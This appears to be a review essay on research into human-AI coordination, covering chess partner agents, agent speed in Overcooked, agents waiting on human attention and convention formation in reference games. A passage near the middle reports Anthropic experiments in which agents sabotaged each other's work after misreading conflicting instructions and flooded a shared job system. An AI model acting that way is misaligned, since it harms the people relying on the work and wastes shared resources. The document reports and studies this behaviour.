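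The version that only set traps scored 62.5%, and the one that only helped scored 57%. Help alone gained 7 points over an even score of 50%, compared with 16.5 for the full expector. The gain might be somewhat larger for an agent that did not misjudge who it was playing, since the weak opponent in fact made half the replies. But a robot clearing a table with someone has no opponent to trap, so 57% is a better guide than 66.5% to what this kind of planning can offer.

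The evidence that the other agents helped their partners is weaker. The attuned agent had no measurable effect on its partner's next move. Both it and the tree agent gained mainly by steering the game into certain kinds of position over many moves. The researchers measured that effect as a difference between the two weak players, so it is unclear whether the agent's partner had an easier time or the other weak player had a harder one.

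In hand and brain, only the expector's guidance improved its partner's moves over what the partner would have played without a brain, by about 0.3 points. The tree agent's guidance made its partner's moves about 0.2 points worse. When the tree agent got its partner to switch to the move it had chosen, the opponents' reply lost 4.8 points, compared with 3.8 when Leela did the same. The tree agent's 60% score, the highest in that game, seems to come more from the opponents' errors than from helping its partner.

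### Handoffs without an opponent

Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because there is no opponent. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) applied the coin-flip idea to two language models that write one solution together. A coin flip decides which model writes each word. The weaker model stays fixed, and the stronger one learns from whether the final answer is correct.

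The stronger model had learned to write arithmetic in a special notation with double angle brackets, which the weaker model did not use. After 20 training updates, the share of the stronger model's solutions with this notation had fallen from 99% to zero, although nobody had told it to stop. Its accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, still above the weaker model's 24%. Similar training without a partner also lowered accuracy but left the notation at 99%, so the handoffs explain the change in notation but probably not the loss of accuracy.

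Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tried the method on competition mathematics with a newer model. They chose to switch between words because a model that hands over only at the end of a sentence can keep control by never ending the sentence. Here the weaker partner was a frozen copy of the model from before training. The scores are the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts:

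| Training | Alone | Taking turns with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.6 | 52.4 |
| With handoffs | 54.9 | 54.7 |
| With a strong penalty for departing from the weaker model | 50.2 | 49.2 |

The model trained with handoffs performed almost as well when the weaker model wrote every other step of the reasoning. The penalty works like the KL anchor that keeps game-playing agents close to human play, and at this strength it made the model worse at mathematics. This suggests that practising with a weaker partner can reduce a model's ability less than imitating one does. However, Jiao and colleagues point out that a good joint score does not prove that the weaker model understood what it took over. It may have worked out part of the answer on its own, or the stronger model may have fixed its mistakes.

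### Which weak partner the agent expects

A position that suits one weak player may not suit another. Hamade and colleagues repeated their games with Maia 1900, which imitates much better players than Maia 1100 does. Agents designed for Maia 1900 still beat Leela when they played with Maia 1100. But in three of the six combinations of agent and game, agents designed for Maia 1100 lost to Leela when the weak players were Maia 1900, with a worst score of 37.5%. In these games, at least, it was safer to overestimate the weak players than to underestimate them. The researchers suspect that agents built for the weakest players take more risks to exploit their mistakes, which backfires when better players don't make those mistakes.

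Playing style mattered as well as strength. The expector designed for Maia scored only 44% when the weak player was Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, reduced to about the strength of Maia 1100. It did better with imitations of 23 real Lichess players. Using the standard Maia closest to each player's rating as its model, it had a median score of 53.3% and was clearly ahead with 18 of them. For two other players, a model of the individual raised the score from 57% to 68% for one and from 53% to 66.5% for the other.

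All these partners were programs, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. The closest later study, *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), used a different agent, a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1500. Twenty-one members of a chess club, with ratings from 400 to 2200, played hand and brain with it. They could choose a role before each move and did not know how strong their partner was.

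The mixed teams won 13 games, drew four and lost four against programs rated close to the human player, but participants rated their partner an average of only 3 out of 6 for trust and 2.4 for cohesion. One wondered, "why does it want me to move that piece?" Another became convinced that the AI was making bad moves deliberately. Maia is supposed to play like a person, but it can only name a piece, so its partner still has to guess the plan.

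Some participants did for Maia roughly what the expector does for its partner. As the brain, they named pieces they thought Maia could do little damage with. Others found this tiring, because they had to choose a piece and also imagine what their partner would do with it. The study shows that people make such allowances for a program they don't trust, but how they would respond to a program that made allowances for people is still unknown.

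### Working out what a partner can do

The expector starts with a model of its partner, but a household robot may have to build one while it works. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) represents a partner as a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as being able to pick things up in the bedroom. Unlike a habit learned in one task, this list can be reused in another. If the robot concludes from one chore that its partner cannot carry objects out of the bedroom, it can plan the next chore accordingly.

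The robot updates the list after each task:

1. It draws 500 possible lists at random.
2. For each one, it plans how a team with those abilities would have done the task.
3. It keeps the lists whose plan comes close to what the team actually did.
4. It counts an ability as present if more than half of the lists kept so far include it.

In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the estimates were almost entirely correct after five tasks. At first, the simulated partner had to correct about 75% of the robot's actions. By the end, the share had fallen below 5% for a partner with few abilities and below 30% for one with many. Some corrections remained because the robot and its partner planned the same actions in different orders.

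The method did less well in a version of Overcooked with ten abilities. It got about two of the ten wrong after five tasks, and the robot gave its simulated partner fewer impossible jobs. But for two of the three types of partner, the number of corrections hardly fell. The kitchen allowed several equally good ways to divide the work, and the robot needs to know its partner's preferences or conventions, as well as her abilities, to predict which one she will choose.

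Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 225 games by 15 people, who played under imposed restrictions such as being unable to handle vegetables. On these recordings, the method got 46% to 75% of the abilities wrong, depending on the restriction. People often chose a reasonable plan other than the one the method had simulated, so it rejected the correct list of abilities. Comparing each game with up to 50 different plans per list reduced the errors to 27% to 39%.

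That is a large improvement but a weak result. Two of the three restrictions removed three abilities out of ten, so a robot that assumed its partner could do everything would have been wrong on 30% of the abilities. The improved method was wrong on 29% and 27%. It has not yet been shown to learn much about real people, and even a correct list would record only whether someone can do a job, not how well or how fast.

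### When easier positions hold a partner back

In simulation, the estimates also adjusted when a partner's abilities changed partway through. With a person, though, the robot may never detect the change. If it takes over every job she once couldn't do, she has fewer chances to learn those jobs and no chance to show that she has learned them.

The chess agents have a similar limitation. The expector maximises the chance of winning the current game with a partner whose skill is fixed. Suppose a player wins 60% of games from simple positions. From complicated ones, she wins 40% of the first ten games and 75% after that, because she has learned to play them. Over 20 games, she would win 12 from simple positions and 11.5 from complicated ones. Over 40 games, she would win 24 and 26.5. An agent that considers one game at a time would always choose the simple positions.

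Matching a partner's level can also make an agent a poor teacher. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance* describes an analysis of more than 20,000 chess players, some of whom had access to chess computers before others did. Weaker players benefited more, but only if the computer was better than they were. Otherwise they could anticipate its moves, which would help them work with it as a partner but meant they learned less from practising against it.

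Education researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma (*AI Assistants Overassist*, 2026). Letting the learner choose does not resolve it. In an experiment in chess clubs, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, students who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, while those whose tutor controlled when help came improved by 64%. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the first group knew they were relying on the AI too much but used it more and more.

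*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern in logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. This evidence is weaker because the people who asked may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

These studies are about advice rather than the positions an agent leaves behind. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) comes closer. It tests a system that shares control of a simulated car and steers learners towards situations they can learn from. Across two studies with 60 learners, those using the system improved their unassisted driving up to seven times as much as those using ordinary shared control. They also had half as many collisions as people practising alone. A position can therefore be safe enough for a weaker partner and still teach her something, but the agent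 has to choose it with both aims in mind.

Leaving the partner in an easy position is still the better choice when the partnership is short, a mistake would be dangerous, or the partner's limit is physical and practice won't change it. In a longer partnership, the choice also depends on whether the partner wants to improve. Someone recovering the use of an arm may want the robot to leave them the difficult reach, while someone who only wants the table cleared may not.

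## Working at the speed of a slower partner

A position that a partner can handle doesn't help her if it changes before she can act. Studies that slow the agent down or make the game wait for the partner can't measure how much this matters.

### One policy at two speeds

Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, measured the effect of speed directly. They trained an Overcooked policy by self-play and paired the same policy with people in two studies. It acted on every frame in the first study, while in the second it paused between actions for intervals drawn from recordings of people playing together.

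After the researchers had excluded people with missing data and people who never did one of the main jobs, 91 participants had played with the fast agent and 85 others with the slowed one, for 20 games each. For comparison, 62 pairs of people played together, and so did pairs of agents. The main measure was a ratio:

team ratio = average deliveries by mixed teams / average deliveries by the better same-kind team

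The same-kind teams are two people or two agents. A ratio above 1 would mean that a person and an agent do better together than either does with its own kind.

The ratio rose from 0.13 with the fast agent to 0.75 with the slowed one. Mixed teams with the slowed agent still delivered significantly fewer soups than pairs of people did (p = .04), so another person was still the better choice of partner.

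The rise in the ratio also exaggerates how much the mixed teams improved, because slowing the agents lowered the denominator, which is the score of a pair of agents. Pairs of fast agents easily beat pairs of people, while pairs of slowed agents only matched them. Suppose pairs of people deliver 10 soups and pairs of fast agents deliver 40. A mixed team with a fast agent would then deliver about 5 soups (0.13 × 40), and one with a slowed agent would deliver 7.5 (0.75 × 10). The ratio would rise almost sixfold, but the number of soups would rise by only half.

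The division of labour also changed. With the fast agent, people did more of every job than the agent did, whether putting onions in the pot, filling dishes or delivering them. With the slowed agent, the partners took on different roles. The agent put more onions in the pot, while people filled and delivered more dishes. A second score, which is higher when partners share the work more evenly, rose from 1.27 to 1.39.

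It is odd that an agent with several times as many moves did less of the work. The researchers' main caveat suggests a reason. The policy had trained only with partners that acted as often as it did, so a person who stood still for several frames was outside its training, just as an unfamiliar route round the kitchen is for other self-play agents. Slowing the agent gave the person time to react and also restored the rhythm the agent had trained with. If restoring that rhythm accounts for most of the gain, training with slow partners might achieve the same without slowing the agent. Roessling and colleagues propose training at varied speeds to test this.

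### Learning how fast a partner is

In an earlier experiment, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained agents with partners of different speeds, although all the partners were programs (*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, 2025). They divided Overcooked into two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. For each job, a partner had a set waiting time between actions, from 1 to 9 time steps in training and from 0 to 10 in the tests. The agent always waited 2 steps. Nobody told it how fast its partner was, and it earned reward only for soup. Unusually, it could choose which job its partner did at any moment.

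That power makes the partner's speed worth knowing. Suppose each soup takes ten moves to prepare and ten to serve. The agent moves every three steps, so either job takes it 30 steps. Its partner moves every two steps when preparing ingredients but only every ten when serving, so the jobs take 20 and 100 steps. If the partner prepares and the agent serves, they can finish a soup every 30 steps. If they swap jobs, they finish one every 100 steps, which is slower than the 60 steps the agent would need alone.

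The agents learned to give partners the job they were faster at. They delivered more soup than either agents without a memory or agents that had trained with a single partner. To find out what the agents remembered, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory, the numbers its network carries forward from step to step. The classifier did no better than chance at the start of a game, but became more accurate as the agent saw more of its partner.

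When the researchers took away the agent's control over who did what, its memory held much less information about the partner's speed, less even than the memory of an agent trained with only one partner. This is probably because an agent that cannot assign jobs mostly has to do whichever one its partner leaves, however fast the partner is. Remembering the speed would rarely change the agent's next action, so the agent would get no extra reward for it. Some information remained, probably because any record of recent events partly reflects how often the partner moved.

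The agents could also revise what they had learned. In some tests, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had the opposite strengths, a change the agents had also encountered in training. Soup production recovered, and the agent moved the new partner to the other job.

Adding slow partners to a training pool may therefore not be enough if none of the agent's decisions depend on their speed. A person would not let an agent reassign her at every step, but it could use milder control, such as taking the job she is slow at and leaving her the other. Human speed is also less regular than a fixed waiting time. A person might pause because she is confused or because she is waiting for the agent to get out of her way, and the agent should respond differently in each case.

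### When the agent is the slow one

An agent that uses a large language model can be slower than its human partner, because the model can take seconds to choose an action that a person chooses at once. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, built a version of Overcooked in which people could give their partner instructions in words. An agent that relied on GPT-3.5 for its decisions took 4.16 seconds to choose a job after an instruction. Players in this game act about three times a second, so a person could make a dozen moves in that time. The agent understood many of the instructions but often let the food burn.

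Their solution was to divide the work between three parts. A "slow mind", GPT-3.5, interprets what the person wants and checks whether it has been done. A "fast mind", a smaller language model, chooses the next job, such as chopping a tomato. A hand-written program then carries out the individual moves. If the slow mind is still working out what an instruction means, the fast mind acts on the person's literal words and switches to the interpretation when it arrives. The combined agent chose a job in 1.07 seconds. Sixty volunteers, 15 for each map, played with it and with versions that lacked one of the two models:

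| Map | Slow model only | Fast model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 80.9 | 92.5 | 114.4 |
| Bottleneck | 102.4 | 103.8 | 130.3 |
| Partition | 33.0 | 57.7 | 100.3 |
| Quick | 60.8 | 71.2 | 117.2 |

The difference was largest on the Partition map, where a wall separates the players and neither can finish an order alone. But in a separate test, the fast model kept making a soup the player had requested even after the order had gone, because it received no signal that the request was complete.

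Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, replaced the fast model with a finite-state machine, a set of hand-written rules for moving from one job to the next. The machine keeps acting while a language model in the background works out the partner's habits and what has been going wrong, then changes the rules. This helped slow, capable models most. With scripted partners, OpenAI's o3-mini on its highest reasoning setting scored 55 in the new design, compared with −43 and −42 in two standard agent designs. Scores can be negative because missed orders lose points.

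In tests with 68 students, the new design averaged 112 points on one map and 161 on a second, while the standard designs averaged 98 to 99 and 115 to 120. All the designs in these tests had the hand-written rules, so the gain came from how the new design used the language model in the background. On the second map, people preferred a version that did not try to infer their habits, although it scored about nine points less. That version did slightly more of the work, and the researchers suspect that people like a partner who does more. It's unclear how much the language model adds to the rules. In a kitchen with no partner, the hand-written rules beat every language model used without them, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their full agent does not consistently beat the rules either.

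How much a slow model loses depends on how quickly the world changes. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) controls that speed by advancing a game each time the model has produced a set number of tokens, the pieces of words it writes in. If the model has not chosen an action by then, the game uses a default, which in Overcooked is to stand still. The paper compares a planner that reasons at length, a reactive model that always answers in time, and AgileThinker, which combines the two. In AgileThinker, the planner thinks continuously. Towards the end of each step, the reactive model looks at the current state of the game, reads the plan so far, and acts.

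Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were averaged over three games, one of them Overcooked with a scripted partner. When the time per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planner's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. The planner's reasoning was often sound, but it was about a situation that no longer existed. When difficulty increased instead of time pressure, the reactive model's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 and AgileThinker's from 0.88 to 0.50.

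No fixed division between fast and slow thinking suits every moment, so the newest work trains a single model to decide how long to think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) made three changes to ordinary training: the game kept moving while the model reasoned, the model saw each new state while reasoning, and the time allowed per step shrank gradually. In the game Snake, with only 50 tokens per step, a model trained in a game that waited for it earned 0.02 of the possible reward. Keeping the game moving during training raised this to 0.55, showing new states during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually shrinking the time per step raised it to 0.85.

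Across Snake and Frogger, the trained model also kept far more of its reward under time pressure than AgileThinker did. The comparison is a little unfair, because AgileThinker got 50 to 400 tokens per step instead of the thousands it was designed for. Neither game includes a partner, so a model can learn from oncoming traffic when delay is harmful, but not how long a person will wait before doing the job herself.

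### Agents that wait for people

In office work, the person is again usually the slower partner. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company, which makes the Claude models. By August 2026, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and they call human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input.

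If that figure is typical, making the agent faster would save little time. In a 100-minute session, the agent works for 20 minutes and waits for 80. An agent twice as fast would save 10 minutes, while a person who replied twice as fast would save 40.

A human partner may not be able to read everything her agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites the study's estimates of how long employees would need just to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Employees have responded by managing their agents more. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the share of interactive sessions spent on this rose from 10% to 22%.

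Hochstein also points out that the study never shows that idle agents harm the business. A waiting agent costs little, and someone who runs five of them may be fully occupied while each is idle most of the time. The interruptions are probably the bigger problem. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger. Hochstein thinks the agents have no good model of what the engineer is doing, so they cannot tell when a request is worth her attention.

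Agents that work only with each other have even less reason to allow for human speed. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), swarms of agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Some swarms were given general instructions to cooperate, some had set roles, including play testers, and some had a chief executive. All three arrangements produced bad games that "did not run at human speed", had inscrutable interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic observed this but did not measure it, and attributes it to the models' poor taste. But the play testers were also agents, so they could have approved a speed or an interface that suited only agents.

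### Slowing down, batching questions and acting without waiting

An agent with a slower partner can slow down, save up its questions, or carry on without an answer. Slowing down suits tasks in which the partners share a space and each has to see what the other is doing. But the agent loses its speed advantage, and Roessling and colleagues' slowed agents lost all of theirs. This is a serious loss where agents compete, as in markets that favour the fastest reply. However, the agent only needs to slow the actions its partner has to follow. It can still plan at full speed during the pauses, as AgileThinker's planner does.

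Batching questions reduces interruptions but delays answers. Suppose an agent has a question every six minutes, and the person needs five minutes to recall the context and one to answer. Answering ten questions separately takes an hour of her time. Asking them all at the end of the hour reduces that to 15 minutes, but by then the questions have waited an average of 27 minutes. If later work depends on the first answer, the agent has either stopped or spent most of the hour building on a guess.

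With many agents, something also has to decide whose question comes first. Hochstein reports that some Anthropic employees have one agent sort the other agents' requests. Another experiment in Anthropic's August report suggests that leaving agents to compete for attention could go badly. Agents that shared a limited system for running jobs began checking it 30 times a second, and in one run only 117 of their 2.4 million requests succeeded.

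Acting without waiting costs nothing when the agent guesses right. In the simplest case, it should go ahead if

chance of being wrong × cost of putting it right < cost of asking

If the agent is 90% sure which file format the person wants, and a mistake would take half an hour to fix, going ahead loses three minutes on average. That is less than the six minutes of her time that a question takes in the example above. But if it is 90% sure which of two databases to delete, it should ask. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic similarly argues that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and it favours training models to recognise when they are unsure and ask.

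The rule depends on the agent's estimates, and it is easy to underestimate how much work it takes to fix a mistake. A person may first have to find the mistake in hours of output that she had no time to read. The agent can also misunderstand the whole situation. In a third experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. All the models tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents eventually worked out that their instructions conflicted, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to step in, although asking at the start would have taken only one interruption.

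## How quickly people learn a partner's signals

An agent that pauses for its partner or asks her a question still needs signals she understands. If they share none, they have to settle on some while they work. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people do this, mostly by having them describe things that have no name.

### How two people settle on a name

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated two students on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 cards showing tangrams, abstract figures made from simple geometric shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and described them so that the other, the matcher, could put hers in the same order. The pair then repeated the task with the same figures.

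According to *Understanding Interactive Graphical Communication*, one director began by comparing a figure to someone ice skating with both arms stretched out ahead, and by the sixth game called it just "the ice skater". In a later study, *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair needed 54 words for a figure the first time, 11 the third time and four the sixth time.

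Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that partners try to minimise their joint effort. The director proposes a description, and the matcher accepts it, questions it or suggests a better one. Once the matcher has accepted a description, both partners can rely on it.

*Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) tracked this process in 83 pairs who typed their messages online. Three quarters of the matchers sent at least one message in the first round, often a question, but only 4% did in the last. After a success, directors tended to drop whole phrases at once, eventually leaving little more than a noun or an adjective. Different pairs ended up with very different labels, and earlier experiments had found that a label does not carry over to a new matcher.

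*From partners to populations* (2021) explains the shortening with a model in which the director weighs how informative a description is against the effort of producing it. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

value = chance of a correct choice − 0.1 × number of phrases

At first, either of two phrases works 60% of the time alone, and both together work 84% of the time. With a penalty of 0.10 per phrase, two phrases are worth 0.64 and one is worth 0.50, so the director uses both. After a few successes, one phrase works 95% of the time and two almost always work. One phrase is now worth 0.85 and two are worth 0.80, so the director drops one. Without the penalty, two phrases would never be worse than one and the director would have no reason to shorten anything, which is roughly the position a language model is in.

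### Pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) ran the task with 109 students and GPT-5. Each pair worked with ten tangrams for 50 turns, and each tangram came up once in every block of ten turns. Partners alternated as director and saw the result of every turn. The researchers did not tell the students whether their partner was a person or a program.

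| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 by the end |

The copies of GPT-5 improved much faster than the people did, but they hardly shortened their descriptions. Pairs of people usually compared a figure to something familiar (68% of descriptions), while pairs of GPT-5 copies mostly listed shapes or mixed shapes with comparisons. Only 5% of the GPT-5 descriptions were pure comparisons.

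People wrote longer messages when paired with GPT-5 than when paired with another person. When GPT-5 was directing a person, its next description of a figure was no more similar to an earlier description that had worked than to one that had failed. This would make its labels hard for anyone to learn.

Jones and colleagues then tested whether the problem was only style. They instructed GPT-5 to compare figures to familiar things, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. In a second experiment, with 142 participants, pairs of a person and this version of GPT-5 used about as few words as pairs of people, and over half their descriptions were comparisons. Their accuracy improved slightly (p = .04) but stayed well below that of human pairs. Yet two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions were brief, consistent and accurate.

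The listener has to fill in what a short label leaves out. "Leaping dancer" works only if both partners pick the same figure as the one most like a leaping dancer. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret the figures in similar ways before they can form a convention, and that a person and GPT-5 may not have enough in common. This would explain why shorter messages alone did not help.

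The comparison favours the copies, though, because the researchers had refined the instructions by running games between copies, and two copies of one model are more alike than any two students. It would be fairer to compare two people with two different models.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested a few pairs of different models. Each pair worked with pictures of 12 baskets over four rounds, and the same partner directed throughout. When GPT-5.2 directed Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 never got above 63%. The researchers ran each combination only once or twice, but the results are what one would expect if copies of the same model do well together partly because they interpret pictures alike.

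In the main experiment, the accuracy of pairs of people rose from 80% to over 90%, much as in the tangram study. But the accuracy of GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92% to 77%, whereas that of Jones and colleagues' model pairs had risen to almost 100%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked, and sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order.

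Members of both groups then worked together to find out why their results differed. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) kept the baskets but varied the instructions in 40 sessions between copies of a model (*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*). When the instructions asked only for informative but concise messages, pairs of GPT-5.5 used about 710 words a round and shortened their messages only a little. When the instructions demanded shorter descriptions each round, the pairs used 76% fewer words. By the fifth round, they described all 12 baskets in about 33 words, and their accuracy was 97.5%.

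The researchers conclude that the instructions explain the earlier disagreement. This is convincing for description length, because the models could shorten their descriptions but did so only when told to. It doesn't explain the fall in accuracy in the first basket study, since accuracy in the joint study was high with either set of instructions. Memory is a more likely cause, because in the first study the models were shown each round's pictures only once, while in the joint study they were also given the pictures from earlier rounds.

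It is also unclear how much two copies of a model learn from each other. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) made artificial pairs by combining rounds from separate games where players had described the same figure at about the same stage. People's wording overlapped less in artificial pairs than in real ones, because each real pair had developed its own labels. For GPT-5, there was no detectable difference. A copy apparently uses nearly the same words whoever its partner is, so two copies can agree without having formed a convention.

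Similarly, *TRACE* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell in which pairs of people improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while pairs of leading models formed no comparable conventions. Jones and colleagues' copies must have learned something, because their accuracy rose by 30 percentage points between the first and second blocks. For example, they might have learned which details of a figure to mention without developing labels that a person would recognise.

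### Training on success and length

Instead of telling a model to be brief, its developers can make brevity part of what it learns. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker model in games with a listener model. Both could see the same four pictures and everything that had happened so far. At each turn, the speaker produced four descriptions of the target, and the listener guessed a picture from each. The training data came from a simple rule:

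best = the shortest description that led to a correct guess

prefer best to every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess

Suppose two of the pictures show kites, and the speaker tries "kite", "people outdoors", "red kite on a beach" and "a red kite flying over a crowded beach". The listener guesses incorrectly from the first two and correctly from the last two. The third description is the best because it is the shortest one that worked, so training makes the speaker more likely to produce it than any of the other three.

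The speaker learns to use fewer words in later rounds because the listener also learns from the game. Once the listener has seen "red kite on a beach" refer to a particular picture, "red kite" may be enough, and that becomes the best description. The rule does not itself require shorter descriptions in later rounds, because it compares only descriptions from the same turn.

Both parts of the rule, success and length, matter. A speaker trained only on success became more accurate, but its messages grew 7% longer over a game. Training only on length produced short messages that left a simulated listener guessing little better than chance.

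The researchers then replaced the listener model with people. Over the course of a game with photographs, the speaker trained on both parts shortened its messages by 41%, and the listeners' success rate rose by about 16%. With tangrams, it shortened its messages by 29%, and success rose by 27%. By the last repetition, people also responded faster to this speaker than to the one trained only on success, which suggests that the short labels saved them effort as well as reading time.

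This is better than Jones and colleagues achieved by prompting, but the task was easier. There were four pictures instead of ten, and the person only listened, so the model never had to understand a label she had invented. The speaker trained only on success was still the more accurate of the two, but its messages were much longer. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that outside such games, a model trained to communicate in few words might leave out something the listener needs to know. For example, a product recommendation could be brief and persuasive because it omits the drawbacks.

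### Signals that fit what people expect

A coloured light on a robot, unlike a word, may have no established meaning for partners to build on. Christie, Nemlekar and Losey's *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors* gives the example of a self-driving car with a light on its roof that shows whether it is about to drive aggressively or defensively. One driver might take orange to mean aggressive, and another might take it to mean defensive. But both probably expect the extremes of the light to stand for the extremes of driving, with everything else in between.

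Their interface adapts to each user but starts from expectations of this kind. It aims to maximise

I(a; θ | s) − KL(π ‖ P₀)

Here θ is the hidden information, such as the car's driving style, s is the situation, and a is what the person does. The first term, mutual information, measures how much the person's actions depend on θ. It is high if she reliably does one thing when the car is aggressive and another when it is defensive. The second term penalises the interface's policy, π, for departing from the signals people expect, P₀, much as a KL penalty keeps a game-playing agent close to human play.

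The researchers tried two versions of what people expect. One is proportionality, which means that a small change in the information should produce a small change in the signal. The other, which they call convexity, is that opposite values should produce opposite signals. If x(θ) is the signal for θ, the penalty for breaking the second expectation is the sum of

‖x(θ) + x(−θ)‖²

Suppose the light's scale runs from −1 (off) to 1 (fully lit). If an aggressive car shows 0.8 and a defensive one shows −0.6, the penalty is only 0.04. If both show 0.8, it is 2.56. The penalty is the same whichever end means aggressive, so the interface can still learn that from the person. She has much less to work out than if any brightness could mean any driving style.

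In simulations, the version based on opposites did best. The two expectations also conflicted when combined, because one spreads signals apart and the other groups them. The experiment with people used only the version based on opposites, so it does not show whether proportional signals help them.

Fifteen participants used the interface to find a hidden treasure and to pass a self-driving car. They ended up significantly closer to the treasure than with an interface that learned its signals from scratch or one that adjusted them to improve the person's score. They also had fewer collisions, although that difference was only borderline significant (p ≈ .05). Participants rated the signals as significantly more consistent in the treasure task, but the other differences in ratings were not significant.

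Other-Play and off-belief learning remove signals that a stranger could not guess. Unlike them, Christie and colleagues' method chooses among new signals according to what a stranger is likely to guess. But the method will slow learning if its designers build in an expectation that people do not hold.

### Measuring how fast a pair learns

Researchers can measure learning speed by counting the rounds a pair needs to reach a set accuracy, by fitting a line to its scores, as Zeng and colleagues did in their first study, or by adding up everything the pair loses while it learns:

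total loss = Σ (best possible score − score in round t)

These measures can give conflicting results, as in Jones and colleagues' first experiment. The table's figures are approximate because they include estimates for unreported blocks, based on steady change between the reported ones. The last column shows the number of wrong choices over all 50 turns.

| Pair | First block with at least 85% accuracy | Gain from first block to last | Total errors |
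|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Third | 12 points | 6.5 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | Second | 43 points | 6.8 |
| A person and GPT-5 | None | 16 points | 19 |

Pairs of people understood each other well from the start and had less room to improve, so the greater improvement in mixed pairs doesn't mean that mixed pairs learned faster. The copies of GPT-5 reached 85% in the fewest blocks, but they made so many mistakes in the first block that their total errors were about the same as people's.

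Total loss is usually the most useful measure, but it depends on how long the partners will work together. After ten turns, pairs of people had made about two errors and the copies more than four. If both carried on at their final accuracy for another 50 turns, the people would make 3.5 more errors and the copies only 0.5. A signal that takes longer to learn can therefore be worthwhile if the partners will work together for years, but not if they meet only briefly.

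The loss should also include effort. Over 50 turns, two people used roughly 650 words, while two copies of GPT-5 used about 2,850. At 250 words a minute, a person would need under three minutes to read the human pair's words and more than 11 minutes to read the GPT-5 pair's. An evaluation that counts only errors would score both pairs equally.

All of these measures apply to the pair, so they do not show which partner did the learning. If an agent adapts perfectly to a person who learns nothing, the pair's score still rises. To measure how easily people learn an agent's signals, researchers would have to stop the agent from adapting or test the person separately. Response times also help, because they can keep falling after accuracy has stopped improving.

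### Which partners people want

People who can choose their partner may not choose the one they score highest with. Early evidence came from Hanabi, where learned agents had overtaken rule-based ones by 2021 but people still considered the rule-based ones better teammates, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). That statement was based on a comparison in a 2021 study by Siu and other researchers. Around that time, people rated an agent trained with Other-Play poorly, although it did very well with other programs.

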